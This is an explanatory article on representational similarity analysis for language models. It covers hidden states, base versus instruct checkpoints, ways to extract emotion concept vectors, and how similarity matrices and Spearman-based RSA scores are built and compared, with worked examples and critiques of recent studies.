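# Representational similarity analysis of language models: comparing families, layers, and base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

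## Why models are compared by their similarity patterns

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the internal states of two systems that receive the same inputs. For each system, a researcher measures how similar its state for each input is to its state for every other input, and records the results in a table called a similarity matrix. The researcher then compares the two matrices. Neuroscientists introduced the method in 2008 to relate brains to computer models, and by 2019 researchers were applying it to language models. It suits language models because two of them rarely represent information in the same format. Their internal vectors can differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the numbers at the same position may not represent the same thing.

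### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a digit, or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Gemma 2, a group of models that anyone can download, has 256,128 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024).

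Each vocabulary entry has a row of numbers, called a vector, in the model's embedding table. The count of numbers in a vector is the model's width. The smallest Gemma 2 model has a width of 2,304, and its embedding table alone contains 590 million of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with 2,304 axes.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer is a block of computation that takes the current vectors, moves information between tokens and passes on an updated vector for each. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, write the scheme in one line:

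$$H^{l} = \mathrm{encoder}^{l}(H^{l-1}), \quad l = 1, 2, \ldots, L$$

Here $H^0$ is the list of initial token vectors, $H^l$ is the list after layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The hidden state of a token at layer $l$ is its vector in $H^l$. In current language models, each layer adds its output to its input vector, so researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream at that layer. A token's hidden states all have the same length, and a 26-layer model produces 26 of them, one per layer.

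The information in a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. The token "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but a few layers later its hidden states in the two phrases differ because the layers have added information from the preceding word. Any comparison between models therefore depends on which layers are chosen.

In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) took hidden states from 104 models. They treat models from the same creator as one family, even if the models differ in size or in whether they are base or chat versions. The table gives the dimensions of some models that recur in this literature. The figures for Gemma 2 come from Google DeepMind's report, and the others come from *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which compares twelve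 small models. The number in a model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions.

| Model | Developer | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind | 26 | 2,304 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google DeepMind | 42 | 3,584 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | 46 | 4,608 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google DeepMind | 26 | 1,152 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Alibaba | 28 | 1,536 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Hugging Face | 24 | 2,048 |
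| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 28 | 3,072 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral AI | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 32 | 4,096 |

The word "family" does not always mean the same thing. Jeong counts Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 as two families when listing models but treats them as one when describing agreement within a family. They are one family under Zhou and colleagues' definition. To interpret a figure for agreement between families, a reader needs to know which pairs of models it includes.

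Models within a family can also differ in more than size. Google DeepMind trained the 27B Gemma 2 model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. It trained the 9B model on 8 trillion tokens and the 2B model on 2 trillion, both by distillation. In distillation, a model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token, while in ordinary pretraining its target is only the token that actually came next. A difference between Gemma 2 2B and 27B could therefore come from size, the amount of data or the training method.

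### From base model to instruct model

A base model is the model produced by pretraining. It continues text, so it may continue a question with five more questions. Developers turn it into an instruct model, which responds to requests, through further training collectively called post-training. Most post-training is of three kinds.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to produce similar responses. In preference training, people or other models judge which of several responses is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model to predict those judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than a judge checks the model's attempts at tasks such as sums with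 known answers or code with tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

Not every instruct model has gone through all of these stages. Gemma 2 was first fine-tuned on English prompts and responses, with most of the responses written by a larger model. It then went through RLHF with a reward model about ten times its size, and Google DeepMind averaged the parameters of models from several such runs. No stage used verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) introduces a new post-training recipe for the next generation and reports that it improves mathematics, chat and instruction-following. Models labelled "instruct" therefore share a purpose, but their training varies from one family to the next.

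Developers often publish checkpoints (saved parameters) of both the base model and the finished instruct model. Comparing the two shows the combined effect of all the training stages between them. To identify which stage caused a change, a researcher also needs checkpoints from the intermediate stages.

Post-training teaches the instruct model a conversation format, with special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. If a researcher includes these tokens only for the instruct model, the base and instruct models no longer receive the same input. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) avoids this problem by giving identical plain text to the base and instruct versions of all three Gemma 2 sizes.

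### Why the vectors do not line up

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B represent grief in the same way. She runs the same stories about grief through both models and gets a vector of 2,304 numbers from the smaller one and 4,608 from the larger. She can't subtract or correlate these vectors directly, because both operations pair each number in one vector with a number in the other, and half of the longer vector would be left unpaired. She could use only its first 2,304 numbers, but the result would be arbitrary.

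Comparing two models' vectors entry by entry is not meaningful even when the vectors have the same length. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both use vectors with 4,096 coordinates, but the 100th coordinate of one model has no particular relation to the 100th coordinate of the other. Two developers trained these models separately, from different random starting values, and nothing in training ties a given piece of information to a given position. If we shuffled the coordinates of a trained model, and shuffled all the parameters that read from and write to them in the same way, the model would still give exactly the same outputs. Yet the original and shuffled models would look almost unrelated in a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison.

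The distances between points stay the same under this kind of change. For example, one model might use two coordinates and place joy at (10, 0), delight at (10, 5) and grief at (0, 0), while a second uses three coordinates and places them at (7, 1, 9), (3, 1, 12) and (1, 1, 1). No column of numbers matches. But in both models joy lies 5 units from delight and 10 from grief, and delight lies about 11.2 from grief, because the second arrangement is the first one rotated and shifted inside a larger space. RSA detects this kind of agreement between distances.

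The base and instruct versions of one model can be compared directly, coordinate by coordinate. They have the same width, and post-training started from the base model's parameters, so the 100th coordinate of one corresponds to the 100th coordinate of the other. The averaging step in the Gemma 2 recipe relies on this kind of correspondence, since averaging the parameters of unrelated models would normally produce a model that doesn't work. For a base and instruct pair, a researcher can therefore use RSA, subtract the two grief vectors, or take the cosine of the angle between them.

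Comparing similarity patterns remains useful because RSA and direct measures can disagree. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) notes in its appendix on representational similarity that emotion vectors can share relationships even when their individual directions differ. If post-training rotated all the concept vectors together, every direct cosine would fall while the similarity matrix stayed the same. An engineer who wanted to reuse the base model's grief direction in the instruct model would need to know about that rotation, but she could not detect it from a high RSA score.

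Another approach is to undo the rotation before comparing the vectors, usually with Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation or reflection that best fits one set of points onto another. Fitting a map risks overfitting. Hollowell uses 171 emotions, far fewer than the 2,304 coordinates of the smallest model, and with so few points an unrestricted linear map could fit almost any arrangement onto any other. Hollowell therefore allows only a rigid map and scores it on held-out emotions. The vision-language study likewise fits on five of its six emotions and evaluates on the sixth. RSA doesn't need these precautions because it fits no map, but it therefore can't show which direction in one model corresponds to which direction in the other.

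### A method from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the same problem earlier. A brain scanner records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, an electrode records single cells, and a computational model of vision has artificial units that match neither. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, describe this as a problem of correspondence, which arises between a model and a brain, two recording techniques, two people, or two species. They computed a matrix for each brain region or model, showing how dissimilar its activity patterns were for every pair of stimuli, and compared these matrices instead of comparing the activity patterns directly. They demonstrated the method with images of objects, comparing scans of early visual cortex and a face-responsive region with computational models of widely varying complexity.

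The matrix can also come from behaviour. Kriegeskorte's page at the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, mentions explicit dissimilarity judgements, how often people confuse two stimuli, and reaction times as possible sources. Any two systems can be compared once each has a matrix over the same stimuli, whatever the original measurements were, but the result holds only for those stimuli.

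*Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019), an early large application of the method to language models, compared five models with brain scans of eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel word by word. The paper credits Laakso and Cottrell (2000) with the idea of comparing unlike representational spaces in this way. The models' vectors had 300 to 1,024 numbers, while each scan had about 40,000 measuring points. Those points could not be matched to the 768 coordinates of BERT, one of the models, but a similarity matrix over the same passages of the story can be computed for both. Abnar and colleagues also applied the method to single models, varying one condition, the number of preceding sentences in the input, and measuring how much the similarity matrix changed. A comparison of a base model with its instruct version has the same form, with training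 as the condition that varies.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) took that step a year later in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They compared BERT with copies fine-tuned for one task each: parsing the grammar of sentences, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. They drew 5,000 tokens at random, which gives almost 12.5 million pairs, computed the cosine similarity of every pair in the original and in the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of values layer by layer. All the models had the same width and a common origin, so the researchers could have compared vectors directly instead.

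Merchant and colleagues chose RSA because of a limitation of the main alternative, the probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states. It can show that this property is still present after fine-tuning, but it can miss everything else that has changed. RSA responds to any change in how the tokens' hidden states are arranged relative to one another. They note that this includes changes with no bearing on the model's behaviour. As a safeguard, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times and averaged over the runs, which few groups could afford to do with a current model.

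Shi and colleagues later used a similar design on models of program code, with five tasks. Researchers can apply the method of these studies to today's chat models, but the results may not carry over because the training differs. BERT learned by filling in masked words using the context on both sides, and each of its fine-tuned copies did one job, whereas chat models are post-trained to respond to almost any request.

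The procedure transfers to language models with little change. *Evolution of LLM Stages*, a student project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, describes it for Llama models of three sizes. Researchers run the same sentences through each model, average the hidden states over each sentence, and build one matrix for every layer. They can then use the matrices to study three questions. The first is whether model families from different developers place the same concepts in the same relative positions, as the Platonic representation hypothesis (the conjecture that models converge on a shared representation of the world) would suggest. The second is at what depth, between the embedding table and the last layer, that arrangement appears. The third is what post-training changes in the arrangement and what it preserves, which researchers can study by comparing a base model with its instruct version.

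## Extracting concept vectors from different models

To build a similarity matrix over concepts, a researcher needs one vector per concept from each model. For a concept such as grief, the model produces a hidden state at every layer for every token of every text about it, and the researcher has to reduce those thousands of vectors to one. This involves several choices, some of which can change the result completely.

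Much of the recent evidence concerns emotions. Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve small models. Hollowell extracted vectors for 171 emotions from each of six Gemma 2 models, using a pipeline that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier paper, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), applies the pipeline to the 27B base model alone and explains each step in detail.

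### From texts to one vector

The researcher chooses a list of concepts, collects texts that express each one, and runs every text through every model. Each model needs its own tokenizer, because its embedding table only has rows for its own vocabulary. The same passage might become 60 tokens in one model and 66 in another, so the researcher matches the models' representations by passage rather than by token. To do this, the researcher reduces each passage to a single vector per layer, by taking the hidden state at one position or averaging the hidden states at many positions.

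The next steps are to average over all passages about the same concept and to subtract the mean over all concepts. At a given layer, with $h_{c,i}$ as the vector for the $i$-th text about concept $c$, $n_c$ as the number of such texts and $K$ as the number of concepts, the concept vector $v_c$ is:

$$\bar{h}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} h_{c,i}, \qquad v_c = \bar{h}_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{h}_k$$

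Centring subtracts the mean across concepts from each concept's average hidden state. It is needed because a model's hidden states tend to share a large component whatever the text is about, a property called anisotropy. Suppose the average for joy is (10, 2) and the average for grief is (10, −2). Their cosine is 0.92, so the two emotions look almost identical. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 2) for joy and (0, −2) for grief, and their cosine becomes −1.

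Centring also makes every vector depend on the list of concepts. The grief vector describes how texts about grief differ from the average text in the set, so adding twenty cheerful emotions to the list would shift it. Grief vectors from a list of 21 emotions and a list of 171 therefore measure different things, even in the same model.

The table sets the two pipelines side by side. The analysis layer is the layer at which a study takes its vectors.

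| | Jeong's twelve-model study | Hollowell's Gemma 2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 21 emotions, including "neutral" | 171 emotions |
| Texts | Short third-person passages | 205,200 short stories |
| Models (base and instruct) | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B |
| Hidden state used | Final token | Mean from the 50th token onward |
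| Centring | Mean over the 21 emotions | Mean over the 171 emotions |
| Cleaning | None | Removes the main directions of neutral dialogues, up to 50% of their variance |
| Number format | fp16 | bfloat16 |
| Analysis layer | Where the emotion vectors are furthest apart | Two-thirds of the way through the model |

### Choosing the texts

Jeong took twenty emotions from Sofroniew and colleagues' list of 171, including pleasant, unpleasant, intense and calm ones, and added "neutral". It is unclear how many passages were used to compute each vector. Jeong's methods section describes several per emotion, but the appendix reports 21 emotion-labelled passages in total, which would be one each.

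*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), an earlier study of nine models, uses the same twenty emotions, with three passages for each. Jeong ran an independent emotion classifier on the sixty passages. Its label matched the intended one for 14 of the 15 passages about being happy, sad, angry, afraid or calm, but for only 13 of the other 45. Jeong attributes the low match rate to the classifier, which can output only seven categories. That is plausible, but the passages for the subtler emotions still lack an independent check.

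Hollowell uses stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Each emotion therefore has 1,200 stories covering the same topics, so subtracting the mean over emotions should remove most of what the topics contribute. With only a handful of passages, the subtraction can't do this. If the only passage about guilt involves a broken vase, the guilt vector will partly encode the vase. Since all the models receive the same passage, this incidental content could even increase the measured similarity between them.

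To check the corpus, Hollowell hand-coded 300 stories, ten for each of thirty emotions. Of these, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the emotion's name. One of the two failures was meant to depict being perplexed but depicted guilt. Hollowell did all the coding, so the check doesn't measure whether a second reader would agree. The vectors also represent emotion as Claude writes it in fiction, which may differ from emotion in ordinary text.

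### One token or many

In these models, a token's hidden state can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The reason to use the final token is that only its state can reflect the whole passage. But the model also uses that state to predict what comes next, so the vector mixes a summary of the passage with a prediction of how it continues. Each passage also gives only one vector, usually from a full stop, so the average over a small number of passages will be noisy.

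Averaging over a story's tokens reduces noise and gives more weight to the words themselves, since the hidden states of words like "scream" and "dark" in a story about terror all enter the mean. Hollowell skips the first 49 tokens because a story's emotion may not be established by then. This rule is simple to apply within Gemma 2 because all six models share a tokenizer, so the 50th token is the same piece of text in each. Across Jeong's models, the 50th token would fall on different words, whereas the end of a passage is the same place for every model.

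### Removing what neutral text has in common

Centring removes only what all the emotion texts share on average. The emotion vectors can still differ in ways that have little to do with emotion, for example if sad stories have shorter sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues added a cleaning step to deal with this, and Hollowell adopted it.

Hollowell ran 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through each model and computed the principal components of their hidden states. These are the directions along which the states vary most, in decreasing order. With $u_1, \ldots, u_m$ as the first $m$ components, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is:

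$$v_c' = v_c - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_j \cdot v_c)\, u_j$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of components that account for half the variance in the dialogues. Hollowell found that removing these components from the emotion vectors of the 27B base model removed 18 percent of the vectors' variance. The removed directions probably encode word frequency, length and formatting, but Hollowell did not measure what they encode.

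Cleaning can change which property the vectors mainly express. Hollowell built a second set of emotion vectors from the embedding tables alone and measured how well their leading component correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Before cleaning, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.07 in the 2B and 9B models and 0.38 in the 27B models. After cleaning, it was between 0.48 and 0.51 in all six models. But the second component's correlation with ratings of arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) fell from between 0.19 and 0.33 to between 0.13 and 0.18.

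Hollowell computes the neutral components separately for each model. This suits each model's geometry but complicates comparing base and instruct versions, because the dialogues are between a human and an assistant, the kind of text on which post-training concentrates. Removing these components may take out somewhat different directions in the two versions, which could account for some of the difference between their cleaned vectors.

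### Reading passages or generating stories

Both pipelines run a finished text through the model. A researcher can instead ask the model to write about an emotion and take hidden states from its output. In the nine-model study, Jeong prompted models for stories about each emotion and took the middle-layer hidden state halfway through each story. Jeong then averaged these states and subtracted the mean for neutral stories.

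The emotion vectors from generated stories lay further apart than those from ready-made passages. In the instruct version of SmolLM2 1.7B, the mean cosine between emotion vectors was 0.357 with stories and 0.665 with passages, and the difference had the same sign in all seven models for which Jeong compared the two. Jeong's significance test compared ten averages, each leaving out one story, with three averages, each leaving out one passage. The test adds little evidence because these averages share most of their data and so are not independent, and the reported p-value of 0.007 is the lowest that comparing ten values with three can produce.

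Larger gaps between vectors don't show whether the two methods arrange the emotions alike. In the twelve-model study, Jeong tested this on the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure below is the rank correlation between the pairwise similarities from two extractions on the same model. It is 1 if both extractions put the pairs of emotions in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

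| What differs between the two extractions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or generating stories, both at fp16 | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings of the generation method | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| fp16 or INT8, both generating stories | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at fp16 or generating at INT8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Jeong interprets the first row as the effect of method alone. This interpretation is hard to accept because the two extractions also differ in token position, layer and baseline. The reading pipeline takes the final token at the layer where the emotions are furthest apart and subtracts the mean over emotions. The generation pipeline takes the midpoint of the story at the middle layer and subtracts the mean for neutral stories.

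The second row shows how much such details can matter. The eight settings are the number of prompts, the number of stories, whether the model picks the most probable token or samples at random, the maximum length, the token position, the layer, the chat template and the baseline. Jeong changed all eight together, so the test can't show which of them is responsible. One possible cause is noise, because on one side of the comparison each emotion vector is computed from a single randomly sampled story and may reflect that story more than the emotion. On the other side, Jeong counts fifty stories per emotion, ten from each of five prompts. But a model that always picks the most probable token returns the same story whenever it gets the same prompt, so only five of the fifty may be distinct.

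Jeong also describes this test inconsistently. The text labels one of the two extractions INT8, which would make the second row the same comparison as the third, but a figure caption labels it fp16. The caption is probably right, since the numbers in the two rows differ.

The last row changes both method and precision. In Mistral 7B, agreement was higher with both changes than with either one alone, so the effects don't simply add up. Jeong concludes that a correlation between two published studies can overstate or understate the effect of any one difference between them. That conclusion holds, but the individual values are hard to interpret without knowing how closely the same pipeline's results would match if it were rerun on new stories, which Jeong does not report.

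Having each model write its own stories also makes the models harder to compare, because a difference between two models' grief vectors may reflect what the models wrote rather than how they represent grief. Hollowell therefore uses the same stories for every model.

### Numerical precision and software

A computer stores each parameter and hidden-state value with limited precision. The fp16 format uses 16 bits per number, while INT8 saves memory by rounding numbers to 8-bit integers. Jeong used INT8 for the two largest models in the earlier study because of a memory limit.

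In Mistral 7B, the agreement between fp16 and INT8 is only 0.215, and Jeong concludes that most of the structure in that model is gone. However, this test used generated stories, so the two extractions may have taken their vectors from different texts. A small rounding difference can change one token, after which the rest of the story may develop differently. The figures therefore measure the effect of precision on the whole procedure, including what the model writes, and don't show what INT8 does to the hidden states for a fixed passage.

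Hollowell found that changing numerical precision had very little effect on emotion vectors extracted from fixed texts. Hollowell ran forty stories for each of the 171 emotions through the 27B base model, once in bfloat16 and once in 32-bit precision. The average cosine between matching emotion vectors was at least 0.99998, and the lowest was 0.9998. Switching hardware caused differences of about the same size.

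The choice between the two 16-bit formats can still matter because fp16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers at coarser precision. In fp16, Hollowell got invalid values at the analysis layer of Gemma 2 27B, and Jeong got them from about layer 12 onward in the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Hollowell switched to bfloat16, while Jeong kept fp16 and took that model's vectors from layer 9, before the invalid values began.

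The choice of software library turned out to matter little. Jeong extracted hidden states from eight models with TransformerLens, a library for studying them. TransformerLens did not support SmolLM2 or Mistral 7B v0.3, so Jeong used Hugging Face's Transformers library for those four checkpoints. Running Llama 3.2 3B Instruct through both libraries gave emotion vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.999998. Jeong tested only this model, at one layer, but there is little reason to expect a different result elsewhere. The two libraries do number layers differently. The Hugging Face list starts with the embeddings, so its entry 12 corresponds to layer 11 in TransformerLens, and a researcher who overlooks this will compare neighbouring layers instead of the same one.

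### Raw text or a chat template

When comparing a base model with its instruct version, the same input format may not suit both, whatever layer or precision is used. During post-training, an instruct model receives nearly all its text in its conversation format, known as a chat template, so a story without the template is unusual input for it. The base model's training may have included few or no examples of that template.

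Hollowell gives the base and instruct models identical raw text, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the changed parameters. But this approach may miss changes that appear only when the instruct model is in a conversation, which is how people normally use it. Applying the chat template only to the instruct model recreates that context but makes the inputs unequal. Applying it to both models makes the inputs equal again, but the base model may have no settled way to process the turn markers.

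The effect of a chat template also depends on which token positions are used. If the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, that marker becomes the final token, and the model uses its hidden state to predict the start of a reply. Averaging from the 50th token onward reduces the template's effect because it excludes most of the markers before the story, though they can still influence the hidden states of later tokens.

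Generated stories make the comparison harder still because, as Jeong notes, base models can't reliably follow a request such as "write a sad story". In Llama 3.2 3B, the mean cosine between emotion vectors from generated stories was 0.441 for the instruct model and 0.633 for the base model. With ready-made passages, the gap was much smaller, at 0.596 and 0.668 respectively. Jeong suggests that post-training amplifies emotion during generation. A simpler possibility is that the base model's stories were less emotional. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap with either method, so the problem doesn't affect all families equally.

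Neither author measured the template's effect separately. Jeong varied it only as one of the eight generation settings. A direct test would run one instruct model on the same passages with and without its template, and wouldn't need a base model.

### Prompts that rearrange concepts

Besides adding noise to a concept vector, the surrounding text can rearrange a whole set of concepts. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) showed that a single rule in the prompt can do this, using sets whose usual arrangement is known, such as the days of the week. Without special instructions, a model's vectors for the days lie roughly on a ring, with Monday next to Sunday and Tuesday.

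David and Fomin told the model that the normal order no longer applied and listed a scrambled one, then asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. For each day they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through the model, averaged it over 36 questions and centred the results. They then compared the distances between the seven vectors with the distances around two ideal rings, one in the natural order and one in the imposed order. On a ring of $N$ items, the distance between positions $i$ and $j$ is:

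$$T_{ij} = \min(|i-j|,\; N-|i-j|)$$

In the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, the correlation with the imposed ring averaged 0.87 over ten scrambled orders, and the correlation with the natural ring was −0.03. When a rule placed the days in a family tree, the vectors grouped by level in the tree instead.

The last token comes just before an answer about the order, so its hidden state may reflect the answer rather than the day. David and Fomin also used prompts that only mentioned a day or placed it in a short story. The hidden states still matched the imposed order better than the natural one, although the difference shrank from 0.90 to about 0.5. The effect also appeared for months and signs of the zodiac in the base version of the same model, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

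At the token for the day itself, the vectors still followed the natural order, but by the end of the sentence they followed the imposed one. Two researchers could therefore run the same prompt through the same model and report opposite results if they extracted vectors at different token positions. Centring also mattered, because the difference between the two orders was easy to miss without it. Before centring, the average cosine similarity was 0.986 for days adjacent in the imposed order and 0.979 for days adjacent in the natural order.

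The emotion passages and stories contain no rule about how emotions relate, so they shouldn't trigger this effect as strongly. When prompts do state relations between concepts, a comparison of models can become a comparison of how well they follow instructions. In Qwen 3.5 27B, the imposed order of the days scored 0.67 and the natural order −0.01, while in the 9B model from the same family, the imposed order scored 0.10 and the natural order 0.44.

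## Building and comparing similarity matrices

Once each model has one vector per concept, the researcher chooses a formula for building the similarity matrices and a formula for comparing them. These choices determine which differences between models can affect the final score.

### From vectors to a matrix

The usual measure of similarity between two concept vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Subtracting it from 1 turns it into a distance:

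$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}, \qquad D_{ij} = 1 - S_{ij}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. The values $S_{ij}$ for all pairs make up the similarity matrix, and the values $D_{ij}$ make up the dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, which contains the same information.

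Suppose that happy, calm, sad and angry are four of the emotions on a longer list. Model A might give this dissimilarity matrix, with rows and columns in that order:

$$D^A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & 0.9 & 1.1 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.8 & 1.2 \\ 0.9 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 1.1 & 1.2 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal is 0 because every vector has distance 0 from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. So only the entries on one side of the diagonal matter, and for $n$ concepts there are $n(n-1)/2$ of them. Four emotions give 6 pairs, Jeong's 21 emotions give 210, and Hollowell's 171 give 14,535.

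Some researchers use one minus the Pearson correlation instead of one minus the cosine, as Wu and Khosla (2026) do for whole-sentence vectors in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. The Pearson correlation of two vectors is their cosine after subtracting from each vector the average of its own coordinates. Centring concept vectors is a different operation, which subtracts the average vector over all concepts. In a model with thousands of coordinates, Pearson correlation removes only one direction from each vector, so the two distances are usually close.

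Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are not equivalent, however. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and a Pearson correlation of −1. If we rotate both by 45 degrees, the cosine is still 0, but one vector now has two equal coordinates, so the Pearson correlation is undefined. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists RSA in its original form, with Pearson correlation, as sensitive to rotation. An appendix table in the survey lists Pearson correlation as unaffected by rotation, but this example shows that the table is wrong on that point.

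Euclidean (straight-line) distance is a third option. Adding the same vector to every concept vector doesn't change the distances between them, so Euclidean distance doesn't need the centring that cosine needs. But it does depend on the vectors' lengths, so a concept with an unusually long vector will be far from everything else.

### The RSA score

To compare two models, the researcher lists the off-diagonal entries of each matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists. The standard choice is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank. With no ties, $N$ pairs and $d$ as the difference between a pair's two ranks, the score is:

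$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The table applies this to model A and a second model, B.

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy–calm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| happy–sad | 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| happy–angry | 1.1 | 5 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| calm–sad | 0.8 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| calm–angry | 1.2 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| sad–angry | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |

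The squared differences sum to 4, and $N$ is 6, so the RSA score is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. In both models, happy is closest to calm and sad is closest to angry. The models differ in which pair is most distant (calm–angry in A, happy–angry in B) and in whether sad is nearer to calm or to happy.

All of model B's distances are smaller than model A's, but this doesn't affect the score because only their order counts. Squaring every distance in B would leave the score unchanged too. This is useful when two models spread their concepts out to different degrees, but it also means that Spearman's correlation treats tiny and large gaps alike. In model B, the happy–sad and calm–sad distances differ by only 0.1, so a little noise could swap their ranks and remove part of the disagreement. The Pearson correlation of the same six pairs of distances is 0.96, because it depends on the sizes of the distances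 and these reversals are small.

The score can also be negative, if pairs that are close in one model tend to be far apart in the other.

### Comparing many models at once

With more than two models, the researcher computes an RSA score for every pair and puts the scores in a second matrix, whose rows and columns are models instead of concepts. Jeong's twelve models give 66 scores, and the 16 models in Wu and Khosla's study give 120. This matrix can show whether the members of a family resemble one another more than they resemble other models. The scores are not independent, however, because if the vectors from one of twelve models are faulty, all eleven of that model's scores with the others will be low.

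Researchers often use this matrix to cluster the models. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, warn that two models can both be close to a third by RSA score yet far from each other, to a degree that ordinary distances don't allow. If models A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as −0.02. With one minus the score as the distance, A and C would be 1.02 apart even though each is only 0.3 from B.

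Many clustering methods rely on the map-like property, known as the triangle inequality. Using the angle whose cosine is the correlation as the distance restores it. The angles in this example are 45.6, 45.6 and 91.1 degrees, and the third is no larger than the sum of the other two. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't affect which of two models is more like a third.

### Comparing a model with a hypothesis

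RSA can also compare a model with a hypothesis. A researcher writes down the similarity matrix that the hypothesis predicts and correlates the model's matrix with it.

For the four emotions, one hypothesis is that a model separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The matrix for this hypothesis has a 0 for happy–calm and sad–angry, which match in pleasantness, and a 1 for the other four pairs. Both models score 0.83 against it. Another hypothesis is that a model separates intense emotions from mild ones, so its matrix has zeros for happy–angry and calm–sad instead. Model A scores −0.21 against this matrix and model B scores −0.62, so model B's distances disagree more strongly with the second hypothesis.

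The score of 0.83 is in fact the highest possible. In both models, the two pairs that match in pleasantness are the closest, so the distances couldn't fit the hypothesis any better. The score still falls short of 1 because the hypothesis matrix has only two values, while the model's distances all differ. When there are many pairs and a share $p$ of them has one of the two values, the maximum is approximately:

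$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This is at most 0.87, and it falls quickly as the two groups of pairs become unequal in size.

Human ratings give a hypothesis matrix with more than two values. If people have rated every emotion for pleasantness, the predicted distance between two emotions is the difference between their average ratings. Pleasantness ratings alone place the emotions on a single line, so a model that also separates them by intensity can't match that matrix perfectly. A researcher can allow for this by using pleasantness and intensity ratings as two coordinates and taking the distances between the resulting points.

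Hypothesis matrices can also help find the parts of a model that carry a given kind of information. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) applied them to attention heads, the components of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. They tested whether any heads represent a relation between words, such as "is the opposite of", in the same way across question formats. They used seven relations, including opposites, synonyms, cause and effect, and singular and plural, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

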